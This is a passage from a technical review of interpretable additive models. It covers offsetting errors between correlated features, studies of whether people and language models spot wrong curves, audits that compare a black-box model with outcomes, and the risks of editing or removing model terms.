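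Zhang and colleagues prefer this approach to any single model because it lets a domain expert choose among the candidates. They add that a single model may be enough for automating a decision predictably, and that the full set matters more for learning about the data.

### Importance for groups of features

If the data determine only the joint effect of several features, an analyst can report the joint effect. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, define the importance of a group as the average size of its total contribution:

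importance of a group = average over cases of |sum of the group's contributions|

A feature group's importance in an EBM can be measured as the average absolute value of its features' summed contributions. For a single feature, this is the usual importance score. The analyst can choose groups after training, and groups can overlap. Adding the contributions before taking the absolute value lets offsetting errors cancel, whereas adding the features' separate importance scores would count each error.

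| Model | Importance of x1 | Importance of x2 | Importance of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 (true) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| 2x1 | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 3x1 − x2 (rival) | 2.39 | 0.80 | 1.61 |

The three models' results differ for the separate features but agree for the pair. Bosschieter and colleagues found the same in a simulation with a million cases, where the outcome depended on one feature and they varied how closely a second feature copied it. As the correlation rose, the copy's share of the importance in the EBM grew until each feature had half, but the importance of the pair stayed constant.

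The separate scores can also help detect cancellation. The rival's scores add up to 3.19, twice the importance of the pair, which means the two contributions often have opposite signs. This is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove an error, because a model that correctly learned 10(x1 − x2) would have separate scores of about 8 each and a pair score of only 1.1. Bosschieter and colleagues give a realistic example in which old age raises a patient's risk, medication lowers it, and older patients take more medication.

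In these cases, a group of features can have a low importance score and still be useful for prediction. In another of their simulations, the outcome was 1 whenever x1 was larger than x2, so the pair determined it completely. But when the two features were highly correlated, the pair scored lower than either feature alone.

A feature's own curve also differs from the population trend because the trend, like a marginal plot, includes the contributions of correlated features. *LucidAtlas* (2025), a paper on modelling how anatomy varies between people, therefore warns against inferring a population trend from one feature's curve alone.

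### Sparse or dense?

Researchers disagree about whether a readable model should use few features (sparse) or many (dense). Zhong and colleagues favour sparse models, which are simpler to read, and report that these models predict about as well as black boxes on most tabular datasets. Chang and colleagues prefer dense models for exploring data, because a sparse model can show no effect of race when it includes that effect in a correlated feature such as zip code.

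Sparse models and EBMs can both mislead an auditor. Suppose x2 is race and x1 is a feature correlated with it at 0.99. If the true function is x1 + x2, a sparse method may return 2x1, which hides the effect of race. If the true function is 2x1, an EBM's rotation through the features can leave a weight of about 0.6 on race after 5,000 rounds, although race has no effect of its own. In an audit, the second error is usually less harmful because it prompts someone to investigate, but it would be serious in a study that reported the effect of race as a finding.

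Chang and colleagues also rank the EBM first only because of this preference. They score five of the algorithms on six properties and add up the ranks, and the EBM narrowly beats XGBoost, 12.5 to 13 (lower is better). One of the six properties is feature density, with higher density counted as better. Without it, XGBoost would win, 9 to 11.5. Caruana, who worked on the EBM's predecessor, co-wrote the paper.

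Siems and colleagues note in their slides that correlated features "often get almost pruned" under the concurvity penalty, although it isn't designed to produce sparsity and they stress that it leaves uncorrelated features alone. A sensitive feature and its proxy are correlated, so the penalty could hide an effect in the same way as a sparse model. Siems and colleagues leave the consequences for fairness to future work.

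An EBM has at least one term per feature, so it becomes harder to read as the number of features grows. In *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023) fitted one to 1,822 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, to predict how fast they would decline. The model had 379 terms, one for each of 369 features and 10 pairs of features. They then used each term's contribution as a feature in a lasso, which could shrink, enlarge or remove a whole term but not turn it upside down. This left 19 terms, with little change in the test error. They chose the strength of the lasso using the same test patients, so the reported error may be slightly too low.

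Nineteen curves are far easier to check than 379, but the reader no longer sees which removed features the remaining ones replace. If an EBM has split an effect evenly between two nearly identical features, the lasso penalty is the same for keeping both curves as for doubling one and dropping the other. Chance differences in the data can then decide which feature appears in the final model. An analyst can keep the full model as a record and check which dropped features are correlated with the remaining ones.

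Some questions about a model's decisions can be hard to answer even when the model is just a small set of curves. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that several kinds of explanation are computationally hard for EBMs and neural additive models when features can take very many values. Many of these explanations become easy to compute when each feature has only a few values, which should be the case for an EBM that stores one number for each of a fixed set of bins.

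However, Bassan and colleagues prove that even with few values per feature, it can be hard to check whether a feature ever changes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an auditor sees from a plot that race adds at most 0.1 to the log odds. To show that race never changes a decision, the auditor must rule out every case where the other contributions bring the total within 0.1 of the threshold. With 30 other yes-or-no features, there are about a billion combinations to check. The proof concerns the worst case, though, and an auditor can check every combination in a model with only six features, like the ones for the COMPAS data.

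## Do people notice a wrong relationship when it is shown?

Experts found the faults in the asthma, heart-rate and groundwater terms by reading plots. These reports come from researchers who were looking for faults, so they can't show how often a reader misses a wrong curve. A few experiments, most published between 2018 and 2022, have measured this, mainly with students, data scientists and online workers. Since 2023, researchers have also tried language models as readers.

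### Plots, trees and rules

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) recruited 50 people who were doctoral students in technical subjects or had taken a machine-learning course. They distilled a neural network for bicycle rentals into several kinds of readable model and gave each participant one of them, with six questions. In the last question, the researchers told participants that the data contained one error and asked where it might be. The error was in the season feature, where demand was low in spring and high in winter.

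The published percentages imply groups of 12, 7 and 6 people, so the table gives counts. Only three of the explanations contained the error.

| Explanation | Described the daily peaks in demand | Found the error | Calculated the effect of a rise in temperature | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive plots, 5 features | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11.7 |
| Decision tree, 5 features | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 17.5 |
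| Additive plots, 2 features | 4 of 7 | – | 1 of 7 | 7.2 |
| Decision tree, 2 features | 0 of 7 | – | 7 of 7 | 6.2 |
| Linear equation, 2 features | 0 of 6 | – | 5 of 6 | 5.2 |
| Five if-then rules | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 14.9 |

The plots clearly helped people see the shape of a relationship, since a gap of 9 to 0 would almost never arise by chance. The gap of 4 to 1 in finding the error is much weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. People with plots were poor at exact calculation, which was easy with a small tree or an equation. All six readers of the linear equation correctly read it as showing that demand rises with the hour, but a straight line can't show two peaks.

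Even with the plots, eight of 12 people missed the error, although they knew there was one and had only five plots to search. Some may have had good reason to hesitate, because the model also included temperature. Its season plot therefore compared hours of equal warmth, and a reader could imagine that a mild day attracts more cyclists in winter than in spring.

None of the participants had to deal with an effect spread over two correlated features. Tan and colleagues created such a case in a separate experiment without participants. They doubled the recorded rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 and retrained the network. A bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and "feeling" temperature, which have a correlation of 0.988. Someone who looked only at the curve for "feeling" temperature would have seen a bump, even though the rentals had been changed based on temperature alone.

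### Does a clear model make people more careful?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that seeing inside a model made people worse at catching its mistakes. In experiments whose analysis was fixed in advance, 3,800 participants used models that predicted house prices. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw a black box.

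Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but didn't follow its predictions more closely. People shown a clear model were also less able to detect and correct its sizable mistakes, and the researchers suspect information overload was the cause. This counts against the idea that people scrutinise a model more carefully just because they can see inside it. But the task was to catch bad predictions, so the study didn't measure whether people would question a coefficient with the wrong sign.

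Data scientists tended to over-trust interpretability tools in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), according to a student's class summary (Jude, 2020). The study examined how they use InterpretML's additive models and SHAP, a software package for Shapley values. The researchers watched 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. The data contained planted faults, including missing values and redundant features. Watching 11 people can show how someone misreads a plot, but the sample is too small to estimate how often that happens. Still, several of the researchers had helped to develop InterpretML, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its failures.

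*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) followed up on the missing-values fault, which resembles hospitals entering heart rates as 0. A simulation confirmed that SHAP values and additive models contain information that identifies the fault. The researchers then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them scatter plots that combined explanations of 1,000 cases. Workers with SHAP values or additive models consistently did better than workers who saw only predictions. They also did better than workers with LIME, which explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple linear model around it.

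The two findings are compatible because a plot can help people find a fault and still leave them too confident about everything else in it. Redundant features are the closest these experiments came to offsetting errors, but the follow-up didn't test them on people.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

Tan and colleagues told their participants that an error existed, a warning nobody gives in practice. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this warning matters. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which one class carried an irrelevant mark, such as a text tag, stripes or a blurred background. In the faulty models, adding the mark to a new picture switched the prediction to that class more than 85 percent of the time.

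They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. One group knew about possible spurious signals, and the other didn't. Participants saw predictions alone or one of three explanations:

- SmoothGrad highlights the pixels that most affect the output.
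- TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user names, such as stripes.
- Influence ranking lists the training pictures that most affected a prediction.

The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
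| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty models conclusively without a warning, and that only TCAV did with a warning. However, with both SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median rating was one point lower for the faulty model than for the sound one, whether or not people were warned. For TCAV, the warning lowered both medians by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious of every model without helping them tell the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

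People struggle to notice wrong relationships partly because someone has to choose what to inspect. A highlighted picture without the tag looks ordinary, and TCAV tests only the concepts that a user thinks of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a more optimistic case that some post hoc explanations may be effective even when the user doesn't know the signal. Its argument is based on a score for comparing explanation methods. The score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but people may still miss it.

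Adebayo and colleagues tested only explanations of image networks, so their results don't show whether readers who get no warning would do better with a glass-box model's full set of curves.

### How good are experts?

The experiments support the claim that additive plots help people with some training in machine learning see the shape of a relationship better than a decision tree does. The experiments don't show that these people reliably find errors.

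The evidence on physicians, engineers and other specialists consists of case reports like the one about asthma. These show that an expert can recognise a wrong relationship in a plot, but not how often experts do, because nobody recorded how many wrong curves the same experts accepted. That number probably isn't zero, since the researchers who spotted the asthma rule in the pneumonia data missed similar terms.

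*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) reports a study in which seven data scientists, recruited through the online issue board of a library for additive models, spent about an hour with a tool for editing the curves of a loan model. The researchers evaluated whether the tool was usable and useful, not whether its users could tell a wrong curve from a right one. They also chose the loan model because reading it takes no specialised knowledge.

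### Language models as readers

Additive models suit language models because each curve can be written as a short list of numbers. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on curves in this form. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly, while GPT-3.5 read 3. GPT-4 also found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of 12 curves that only rise or only fall, but wrongly put 9 of 50 other curves in that category, most of which came close to fitting it. Both models are now several generations old.

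Bordt and colleagues turned some of the curves upside down to check whether GPT-4 was describing them or repeating what it had learned in training. When the inverted model of survival on the Titanic favoured men, GPT-4 described the effect correctly and called it counterintuitive. When they inverted a model that identifies a species of iris, the published part of GPT-4's description linked the species to longer petals, the opposite of the original. It recommended checking with an expert but didn't call the result odd. So a language model that reads a curve accurately may still not flag a wrong relationship.

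Bordt and colleagues also gave GPT-4 one curve at a time, because the whole pneumonia model took up 43,592 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and GPT-4 could handle about 32,000. GPT-4 then combined its summaries of the curves. Two curves that cancel each other never appear side by side this way, so the summaries could easily omit the cancellation. Newer models can take in all the curves at once.

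Two years later, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a much harder test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models, including EBMs, on data from stroke patients and made three flawed copies of each. A flaw was a subgroup with a predicted risk that was too low, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an artificial step. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It saw no plots and could only run code that queried the model's predictions.

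GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. A script that Liu and Yang had written for these three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws. The instructions to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds, so the test doesn't show how well it would find a kind it hadn't been told about. The flaws were large, and no error in another feature compensated for them.

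Many of the reported problems were false alarms. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 60 percent failed the test Liu and Yang had set in advance. Most of these were real but small steps, while 15 percent of all 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. EBMs had the most reported problems, 22.5 per run, presumably because their curves consist of steps. In the unflawed models, GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs. The first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of those runs, so a problem listed first is not necessarily serious.

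### Two errors of judgement

A reader can accept a wrong curve because an explanation makes it seem plausible. Such explanations are easy to produce. In the pneumonia model, for example, risk falls at very high creatinine levels. GPT-4 called this surprising and suggested that either few patients have such high levels or those who do receive more aggressive care. The drop would be an accident of the data under the first explanation and real under the second. A clinician reasonably rated the answer accurate and potentially useful, but the answer gives no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

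An explanation for a curve is weak evidence that the curve is correct if we could explain a wrong curve almost as often. Suppose a specialist can explain 90 percent of correct curves and 80 percent of wrong ones. If a curve had an even chance of being correct, finding an explanation raises that chance only to 53 percent. This is a practical concern for the dips in risk at certain blood pressures. Treatment thresholds explain the dips well, but in Chang and colleagues' simulation, tree-based models learned a similar drop from outcomes generated from a smooth curve.

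Showing people inverted curves would be a good test for them as well. If specialists explain the inverted curve as readily as the original, their explanation is poor evidence that either curve is right. Readers can also guard against this by writing down the direction they expect before they see the plot.

People can also make the opposite error and reject a correct relationship because it looks unfamiliar. The negative weight on bedrooms in King County may be right for houses of equal size, and a suppressor variable needs a weight that makes no sense on its own. Changing either weight could make the model worse. There is less evidence that people make this error than that they over-trust, and it consists mostly of examples like these.

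Liu and Yang's results give some idea of how often an unfamiliar relationship is real. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models, and 68 of them (11 percent) held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of random feature pairs. All 17 of the established relationships they tested held, although a statistical scan had selected those for their strength. It is therefore reasonable to doubt an unfamiliar curve, but deleting all 601 relationships would also have removed the 68 that held. Some of the other 533 may also be real, because a weak effect can fail to reach significance even among about 7,600 patients.

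## How can a suspected relationship be tested and repaired?

An odd-looking curve can be an error that another feature offsets, a poor fit, the effect of an unrecorded factor, or a correct finding. An analyst can usually narrow down these explanations with five tests, starting with those that need only the existing data. It is best to run them before changing the model, because an edit that repairs one fault can make another worse.

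### Five tests

Suppose an analyst doubts the negative weight on x2 in two different models. Both have the usual correlation of 0.99. One model is the rival, 3x1 − x2, where the sign is wrong. The other is 10x1 − 10x2, which is the true function for its own data, so the sign is right. With plenty of data, the tests would give these results:

| Test | Wrong sign (3x1 − x2) | Right sign (10x1 − 10x2) |
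|---|---|---|
| Share of x2's variance that x1 predicts | 98% | 98% |
| Mean squared error after removing x2 and refitting | falls from 1.08 to 1.02 | rises from 1.00 to 2.99 |
| Mean squared error after a refit that forbids a negative weight on x2 | falls from 1.08 to 1.02 or less | rises from 1.00 to 2.99 |
| Slope of the model's errors against x1 − x2 | −2 | 0 |
| Mean squared error on new data without the correlation | 9 | 1 |

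To check how strongly the suspect feature depends on the others, the analyst predicts it from all of them with a flexible method, since pairwise correlations can miss some of the dependence. A good prediction means that an offsetting error is possible and would barely reduce accuracy, but not that one exists. The table has the same 98 percent in both columns. If the other features predict almost nothing about x2, their curves can't offset an error in its curve. The analyst should then look for a misfit, an unrecorded variable or a main effect left inside a pair term.

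Next, the analyst removes the feature and refits the model. If the test error stays the same or falls, the other features can replace it in prediction, but it may still have an effect. In the left column, x2 has a true effect of 1, which is absorbed into x1's weight of 1.99 after the refit. If the error clearly rises, the feature contains information that the others lack, and its odd sign may be needed. Removing x1 instead would change the rival's weight on x2 from −1 to 1.99. This change doesn't prove that the original sign was a mistake. The bedroom coefficient in King County also changed sign after such a refit, and its original sign may well be correct.

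Refitting the model with a constraint tests whether the suspicious shape is needed to fit the data. A sign constraint rules out a negative weight, and a monotonicity constraint prevents a curve from falling (or from rising) anywhere. A constraint can never improve the training error, because an unconstrained search could have chosen the same model, so the test is whether the error increases by more than chance would produce. Suppose least squares returns a weight of −1 on x2. Forbidding negative weights then raises the training error by about 2 percent of the noise variance, whatever the sample size. With 100 cases, the weight is only 1.4 standard errors below zero, and the constraint is easy to defend. With 10,000 cases, it is 14 standard errors below zero, and the same 2 percent increase is strong evidence against the constraint.

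If constraining a model to the expected shape reduces its accuracy only slightly, the data are compatible with that shape, but the result isn't evidence for it, because the analyst imposed it. A large loss of accuracy means that the expectation is wrong or that the records contain a confounded pattern. For example, a model prevented from treating asthma as protective should lose some accuracy on the pneumonia records, because the patients with asthma did die less often.

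The analyst can also look at cases where the correlated features diverge. For the rival, the outcome minus the prediction equals −2(x1 − x2) plus noise, so plotting these errors against x1 − x2 shows a downward trend. With about 50 fresh cases, the expected slope is two standard errors from zero. Comparing the overall errors of the rival and the true function takes about 210 cases and requires having the true function. The cases must be fresh because least squares makes the errors on its own training data uncorrelated with every feature, so plotting those errors would show no trend even if an unlucky training sample had produced a wrong model.

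A clear slope means the model divides the effect wrongly between the correlated inputs for these cases, although the cases may also be unusual in some unrecorded way. For example, a house with six bedrooms and little floor area might be a boarding house. A flat line is evidence for the model only if there are enough divergent cases to detect a slope, so the analyst should report the range of slopes consistent with the data.

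If this leaves the matter undecided, settling it requires data in which the two features are less correlated. Investigators can seek out rare combinations, such as large houses with few bedrooms, or run an experiment that sets one feature independently of the other. If the odd weight remains with the new data, it didn't come from an offset between these two features. If it disappears, either the original data had left it undetermined or the original model had fitted it badly. Random assignment also removes confounding, but seeking out rare combinations doesn't, because whatever made those houses unusual may also affect their price.

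### Comparing a black box with the outcomes

Outsiders often can't retrain a black box or even query it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) proposed an audit that needs only a table of cases with the black box's scores, the real outcomes and at least some of the features. The audit fits two additive models to the same cases and features, one to predict the scores and the other to predict the outcomes. Subtracting one model's curves from the other's shows where the scores assign more or less risk than the outcomes support.

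A difference between the models is evidence because the score is supposed to predict the outcome, and if it did so perfectly, the two sets of curves would nearly match. Fitting both models with the same method also helps, since any distortion it introduces, such as smoothing over jumps, affects both sets of curves. The scores may need to be transformed first. A Chicago police score hardly distinguished levels of risk below 350 and then rose steeply, so Tan and colleagues transformed it to be linear in the log odds of the outcome. They also drew 95 percent confidence intervals around the differences.

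Two tests of the method used scores whose construction was partly known. The first was a published score that predicts whether a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, adding 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances. Given 126,457 stops and 40 features, the student model recovered those three weights and gave the other features zero. The second was a Chicago score that predicts involvement in a shooting. The police had named eight features it uses and eight it doesn't, including race and sex. The student gave weight only to the eight used features, while the model trained on outcomes also showed effects for the others. This is good evidence that a student doesn't automatically spread a score's effects over unused features, though no correlations between the used and unused features were reported for either test.

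Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, the reoffending score. The student and the outcome model agreed on the number of prior offences and on ages 20 to 70. They disagreed at ages 18 and 19, where the score assigned low risk although reoffending appeared to be highest. The score also overstated risk for Black defendants and for women, and understated it for white defendants and for men, relative to the outcomes.

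These disagreements have several possible causes besides a wrong relationship in COMPAS:

- Few cases. Only 3 percent of the defendants were between 18 and 20, and 0.5 percent were over 70.
- Different complexity. Very young age interacted strongly with sex, type of charge and length of stay. If COMPAS can't represent these interactions, it may compensate with a low score for all young defendants.
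- Deliberate simplicity. The developers may have kept the score simple at extreme ages, where outcomes are erratic.
- Missing features. COMPAS may use information that the auditors lack.

To check for missing features, Tan and colleagues tested whether the student tends to fit badly in the same cases as the outcome model. A missing feature that affects both the score and the outcome would produce this pattern. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores they audited. No student predicted COMPAS well. The typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, even for a random forest, and adding 3,000 people to the training data only reduced it from 2.00 to 1.98. The COMPAS differences are therefore good reasons to investigate, but they don't establish how the score works.

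The gap on race between COMPAS and the outcome model depends partly on the algorithm used to fit the outcome model. Chang and colleagues' additive models of reoffending in the same county gave different results for race despite nearly equal accuracy. Tan and colleagues point out that the recorded outcomes may also be biased.

Agreement can also be misleading when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the black box is the rival and the auditor fits both additive models with the ridge penalty of 0.1 used earlier. The student would be about 1.13x1 + 0.77x2, and the outcome model about 0.95x1 + 0.95x2. The auditor would see differences of 0.18 and −0.18, but the real differences are 2 and −2. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a confounded relationship, because both models would share it.

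### An audit with a randomised experiment

Enouen, Sun and Liu (2023), in *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms*, extended this comparison with data from a randomized experiment. A blood bank had randomly chosen which of 60,000 potential donors to invite by text message to give blood. Enouen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how much a message would increase a person's donation, which the blood bank could use to decide whom to invite. They then fitted an additive student to the network and a separate additive model to the real donations.

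Single-feature curves captured about 90 percent of the variance in the network's predictions, and adding pair terms raised this to 98.5 percent. How recently and how often people had donated mostly had similar effects in the student and the outcome model. But the network exaggerated effects where there was little data, such as among people over 40, and it gave the combination of gender and weight more influence than the donation data supported.

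To repair the network, they subtracted the suspect terms from its predictions or replaced them with the corresponding terms from the outcome model. Because the blood bank had sent the messages at random, they could estimate the result of any new invitation rule from the people whose assignment matched it. The table shows the value of donations per person in Chinese yuan and the ratio of the groups' invitation rates under the rule, where 100 percent means equal rates.

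| Repair | Value (gender) | Ratio (gender) | Value (age) | Ratio (age) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 92.4% | 2.97 | 85.0% |
| Remove the term | 2.98 | 98.6% | 2.97 | 94.6% |
| Replace it with the outcome model's term | 3.00 | 98.5% | 2.93 | 94.5% |

The uncertainty in each value is above 0.1, so the repairs did not detectably worsen them. Removing only 80 percent of the age terms gave a better ratio (98.4 percent) than removing them completely. Enouen and colleagues suggest that complete removal overcorrects. That would make sense if the remaining features favour the other age group and the age terms had partly offset this.

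In their simulation, however, removing the terms for a sensitive feature made estimates of individual effects less accurate. An additive model with pair terms had a squared error of about 0.006 to 0.007 before the removal, regardless of how strongly the sensitive feature was correlated with the features that mattered, and between 0.031 and 0.078 afterwards. The experiment randomised only the messages, so it can show that an edited rule works about as well as the original, but not whether gender itself causes people to respond differently.

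### When agreement reveals the fault

An audit can also find that a black box has just learned the rule used to compute its training labels. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, studied labels computed from the input features. Doctors grade liver function in intensive care from 0 to 4 by comparing bilirubin, a substance in the blood, with four thresholds. A model that receives bilirubin as a feature and this grade as its label can relearn the thresholds. It will then do very well in testing but fail for patients without a bilirubin measurement.

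Their test has two steps:

1. Fit additive models to different combinations of candidate features, and find the simplest one that reproduces the label best.
2. Fit a model with all the candidates, and check whether the curves for the other features become flat.

In data from 620 patients, four blood measurements other than bilirubin explained 26 percent of the variation in the liver grade, and each had a visible curve. When Hagmann and colleagues added bilirubin, the explained variation rose to 100 percent. The bilirubin curve had steps at the official thresholds, and the other four curves went flat.

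They then applied the test to the predictions of a neural network with 43 features. Bilirubin alone reproduced 99 percent of the variation in the network's output. The student's bilirubin curve closely resembled that of the outcome model, which was fitted to the real labels, and in this case the resemblance exposed the problem. When they withheld bilirubin from the trained network, it predicted a grade of 0 in 99.7 percent of cases. Its accuracy fell from 97 to 76 percent, about what a constant guess of 0 would achieve.

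The test finds features that are sufficient in the data, which may not be all the features in the definition. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, officially requires both a suspected infection and a certain level of organ failure. The test flagged only the suspected infection, because all but 522 of 28,122 infection records also met the organ-failure condition. Flat curves are also easy to recognise here because the labels contain almost no noise. With noisy outcomes and a correlation of 0.99, a feature with no effect would seldom get a perfectly flat curve.

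### The danger of editing one term

An additive model seems easy to repair, since anyone can delete or redraw a curve. Caruana and colleagues proposed this for the asthma term. But if two curves offset each other, changing one removes only half of the error. The rival illustrates the risk:

| Change to 3x1 − x2 | Resulting model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3x1 − x2 | 1.08 |
| Delete the x2 term | 3x1 | 2.04 |
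| Give x2 its correct weight | 3x1 + x2 | 5.00 |
| Remove x2 and refit | 1.99x1 | 1.02 |
| Give x2 its correct weight and refit x1 | x1 + x2 | 1.00 |

Correcting only x2 does the most damage, because its weight of −1 offsets the weight of 3 on x1. An expert who is sure about one curve should therefore hold that curve fixed and refit the others.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that lets doctors and data scientists edit curves without writing code. A user can select a stretch of a curve and delete it, drag it, or replace it with either a straight line or the closest curve that never falls, which the tool finds by isotonic regression. For example, if 30 patients have a contribution of 0.5 and the next 10 have 0.2, isotonic regression gives all 40 the weighted average of 0.425. The tool keeps a history of edits and shows their effect on accuracy, including for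 subgroups.

A monotonicity edit after training changes one curve and leaves the others unchanged, whereas a refit with a monotonicity constraint can adjust them all. The closest never-falling curve to the rival's line for x2 is flat, so the edit would amount to deleting that line and would raise the error to 2.04. The constrained refit would have an error of 1.02 or less.

The tool warns users about correlated features. When someone selects part of a curve, it compares the cases in that range with all the training cases on every other feature, then lists the features by how much they differ. This can reveal dependence that exists only in part of the range, or between a numerical feature and a categorical one. In a pneumonia model, the predicted risk for patients aged about 100 was as low as for patients 30 years younger. Raising it to match the risk for slightly younger patients affected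 28 people in the sample, and the display showed that they were disproportionately women. With so few people, though, the share of women would vary by about 9 percentage points by chance.

The display shows which features go together, but not whether their curves offset each other. It would list x1 beside x2 for both the rival and a correct model, so the user would still have to inspect the curve for x1 and refit. The accuracy display would show the jump to 2.04, but it can also discourage users from making a good edit. Correcting a confounded relationship should lower accuracy on the old records, because they contain the confounding. In the edit for very old patients, accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two people out of 5,000, which is little evidence for or against the edit.

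*Interpretability, Then What?* reports how a physician used the tool on a model of sepsis treatment in 26,564 children. The team flattened a dip in predicted risk at temperatures of 103 to 104 °F, which arose possibly because doctors wait to see how a child responds to fever medicine. They also removed a fall in risk at very low blood pressure. Many of those readings were probably errors, but the physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case. For rapid breathing, they used the monotonicity tool because a straight line would have erased a plateau that fits children with asthma or bronchiolitis. These edits are reasonable safety decisions rather than estimates of the true curves, and the team would have made different ones for a disease where false alarms do more harm.

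The seven data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about what to edit. The model gave applicants with very little debt a lower chance of repaying than those with slightly more. Five of the seven thought the pattern made sense, because such applicants may have little experience with credit. Two of the five raised the debt curve anyway. One explained that other features, such as the number of open accounts, would capture inexperience. But the curves for those features were fitted together with the original debt curve, and they would take over its effect only after a refit. Another participant preferred retraining until the model learned the expected pattern. This avoids the problem but can mean trying models until one confirms the expectation.

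### Where the effect of a removed feature goes

Refitting has a danger of its own. If the features have linear effects, removing x2 and refitting changes the weight on x1 to

own effect of x1 + correlation × effect of x2

when both features have the same variance. In the two-feature example this is 1 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.99. That is what an analyst wants if x2 is redundant, but not if x2 is race and the aim is to stop it from influencing the score. The refitted model contains nearly all of the effect of race, relabelled as an effect of x1. Tan and colleagues warn that dropping a protected feature spreads the bias over everything correlated with it, where it is harder to find or correct.

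To remove a feature's unwanted effect, it is better to keep the feature during training and delete its term afterwards than to refit the model without it. If the model has correctly learned x1 + x2, deleting the x2 term leaves x1, with no trace of x2. The mean squared error rises to 2.00, compared with 1.02 for the refit, which does better because it keeps the unwanted effect. But deletion works only if the model has divided the effects correctly between the features. In the rival model, deletion leaves 3x1, which is further from x1's own effect than the refit is, so the analyst has to run the tests before choosing a repair.

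The proposals for asthma differ in the same way:

- Deleting the term raises its contribution from about −0.2 to 0. Wang and colleagues call this conservative, because doctors believe that asthma raises the risk. Related terms, such as wheezing, may still contain some of the benefit of faster care.
- Redrawing the term as harmful matches the doctors' belief, but someone has to choose a number that the records can't provide.
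- Removing the feature and retraining passes its effect to its correlates. Patients who wheeze but don't have asthma could then get risk estimates that are too low.
- Retraining without asthma patients keeps their special care out of the model, but the model would then treat them like otherwise similar patients without asthma.
- Relabelling every asthma patient as a death would stop the model from calling them safe. Caruana and colleagues concede that this confuses care with death, and it would greatly exaggerate the risk.
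- Adding the missing information, such as a recent visit to a lung specialist, is what Weld and Bansal suggest. It addresses the cause most directly. However, the care that helped these patients came largely after they reached the hospital, so a model that decides on admission can't use it as an input.

Nobody has compared these repairs on patients who received equal care, which is what it would take to rank them.

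### Omitted variables in neural networks

A neural network that takes images as input can use an omitted variable even if the data has no column for it. Pfeuffer and colleagues give the example of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. Social factors make men more likely to misuse alcohol, and a brain scan reveals a person's sex. A network may therefore assign a higher risk to any brain that looks male, even one that shows no sign of the disorder.

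They prove that this is the removed-feature problem in general form. Let X be the image and Z the omitted variable, and suppose that the outcome is the sum of an effect f(X), an effect h(Z) and noise. A network trained on X alone then learns

f(X) + E[h(Z) | X]

where the second part is the average effect of Z among cases with that image. For the linear example it gives x1 + 0.99x1, the same 1.99 as before.

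Many existing methods try to fix this by making the predictions uncorrelated with the sensitive feature Z, but a model can still misattribute Z's effect when they are. In the two-feature example, subtracting the part of 1.99x1 that x2 predicts leaves 1.99(x1 − 0.99x2). This is uncorrelated with x2, but it still responds to x1 about twice as strongly as it should.

Pfeuffer and colleagues instead include Z as a separate term. They train a network, keep the image features it has learned, and refit only its last layer together with the term for Z, using a ridge penalty to stabilise the refit. The two stages use different cases because the network can fit chance patterns in its training cases, which would bias a refit on those same cases. To predict for a new person, they average the output over the distribution of Z, so that the person's own Z has no direct influence on the prediction. This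 is a more careful version of keeping a feature during training and removing its effect afterwards.

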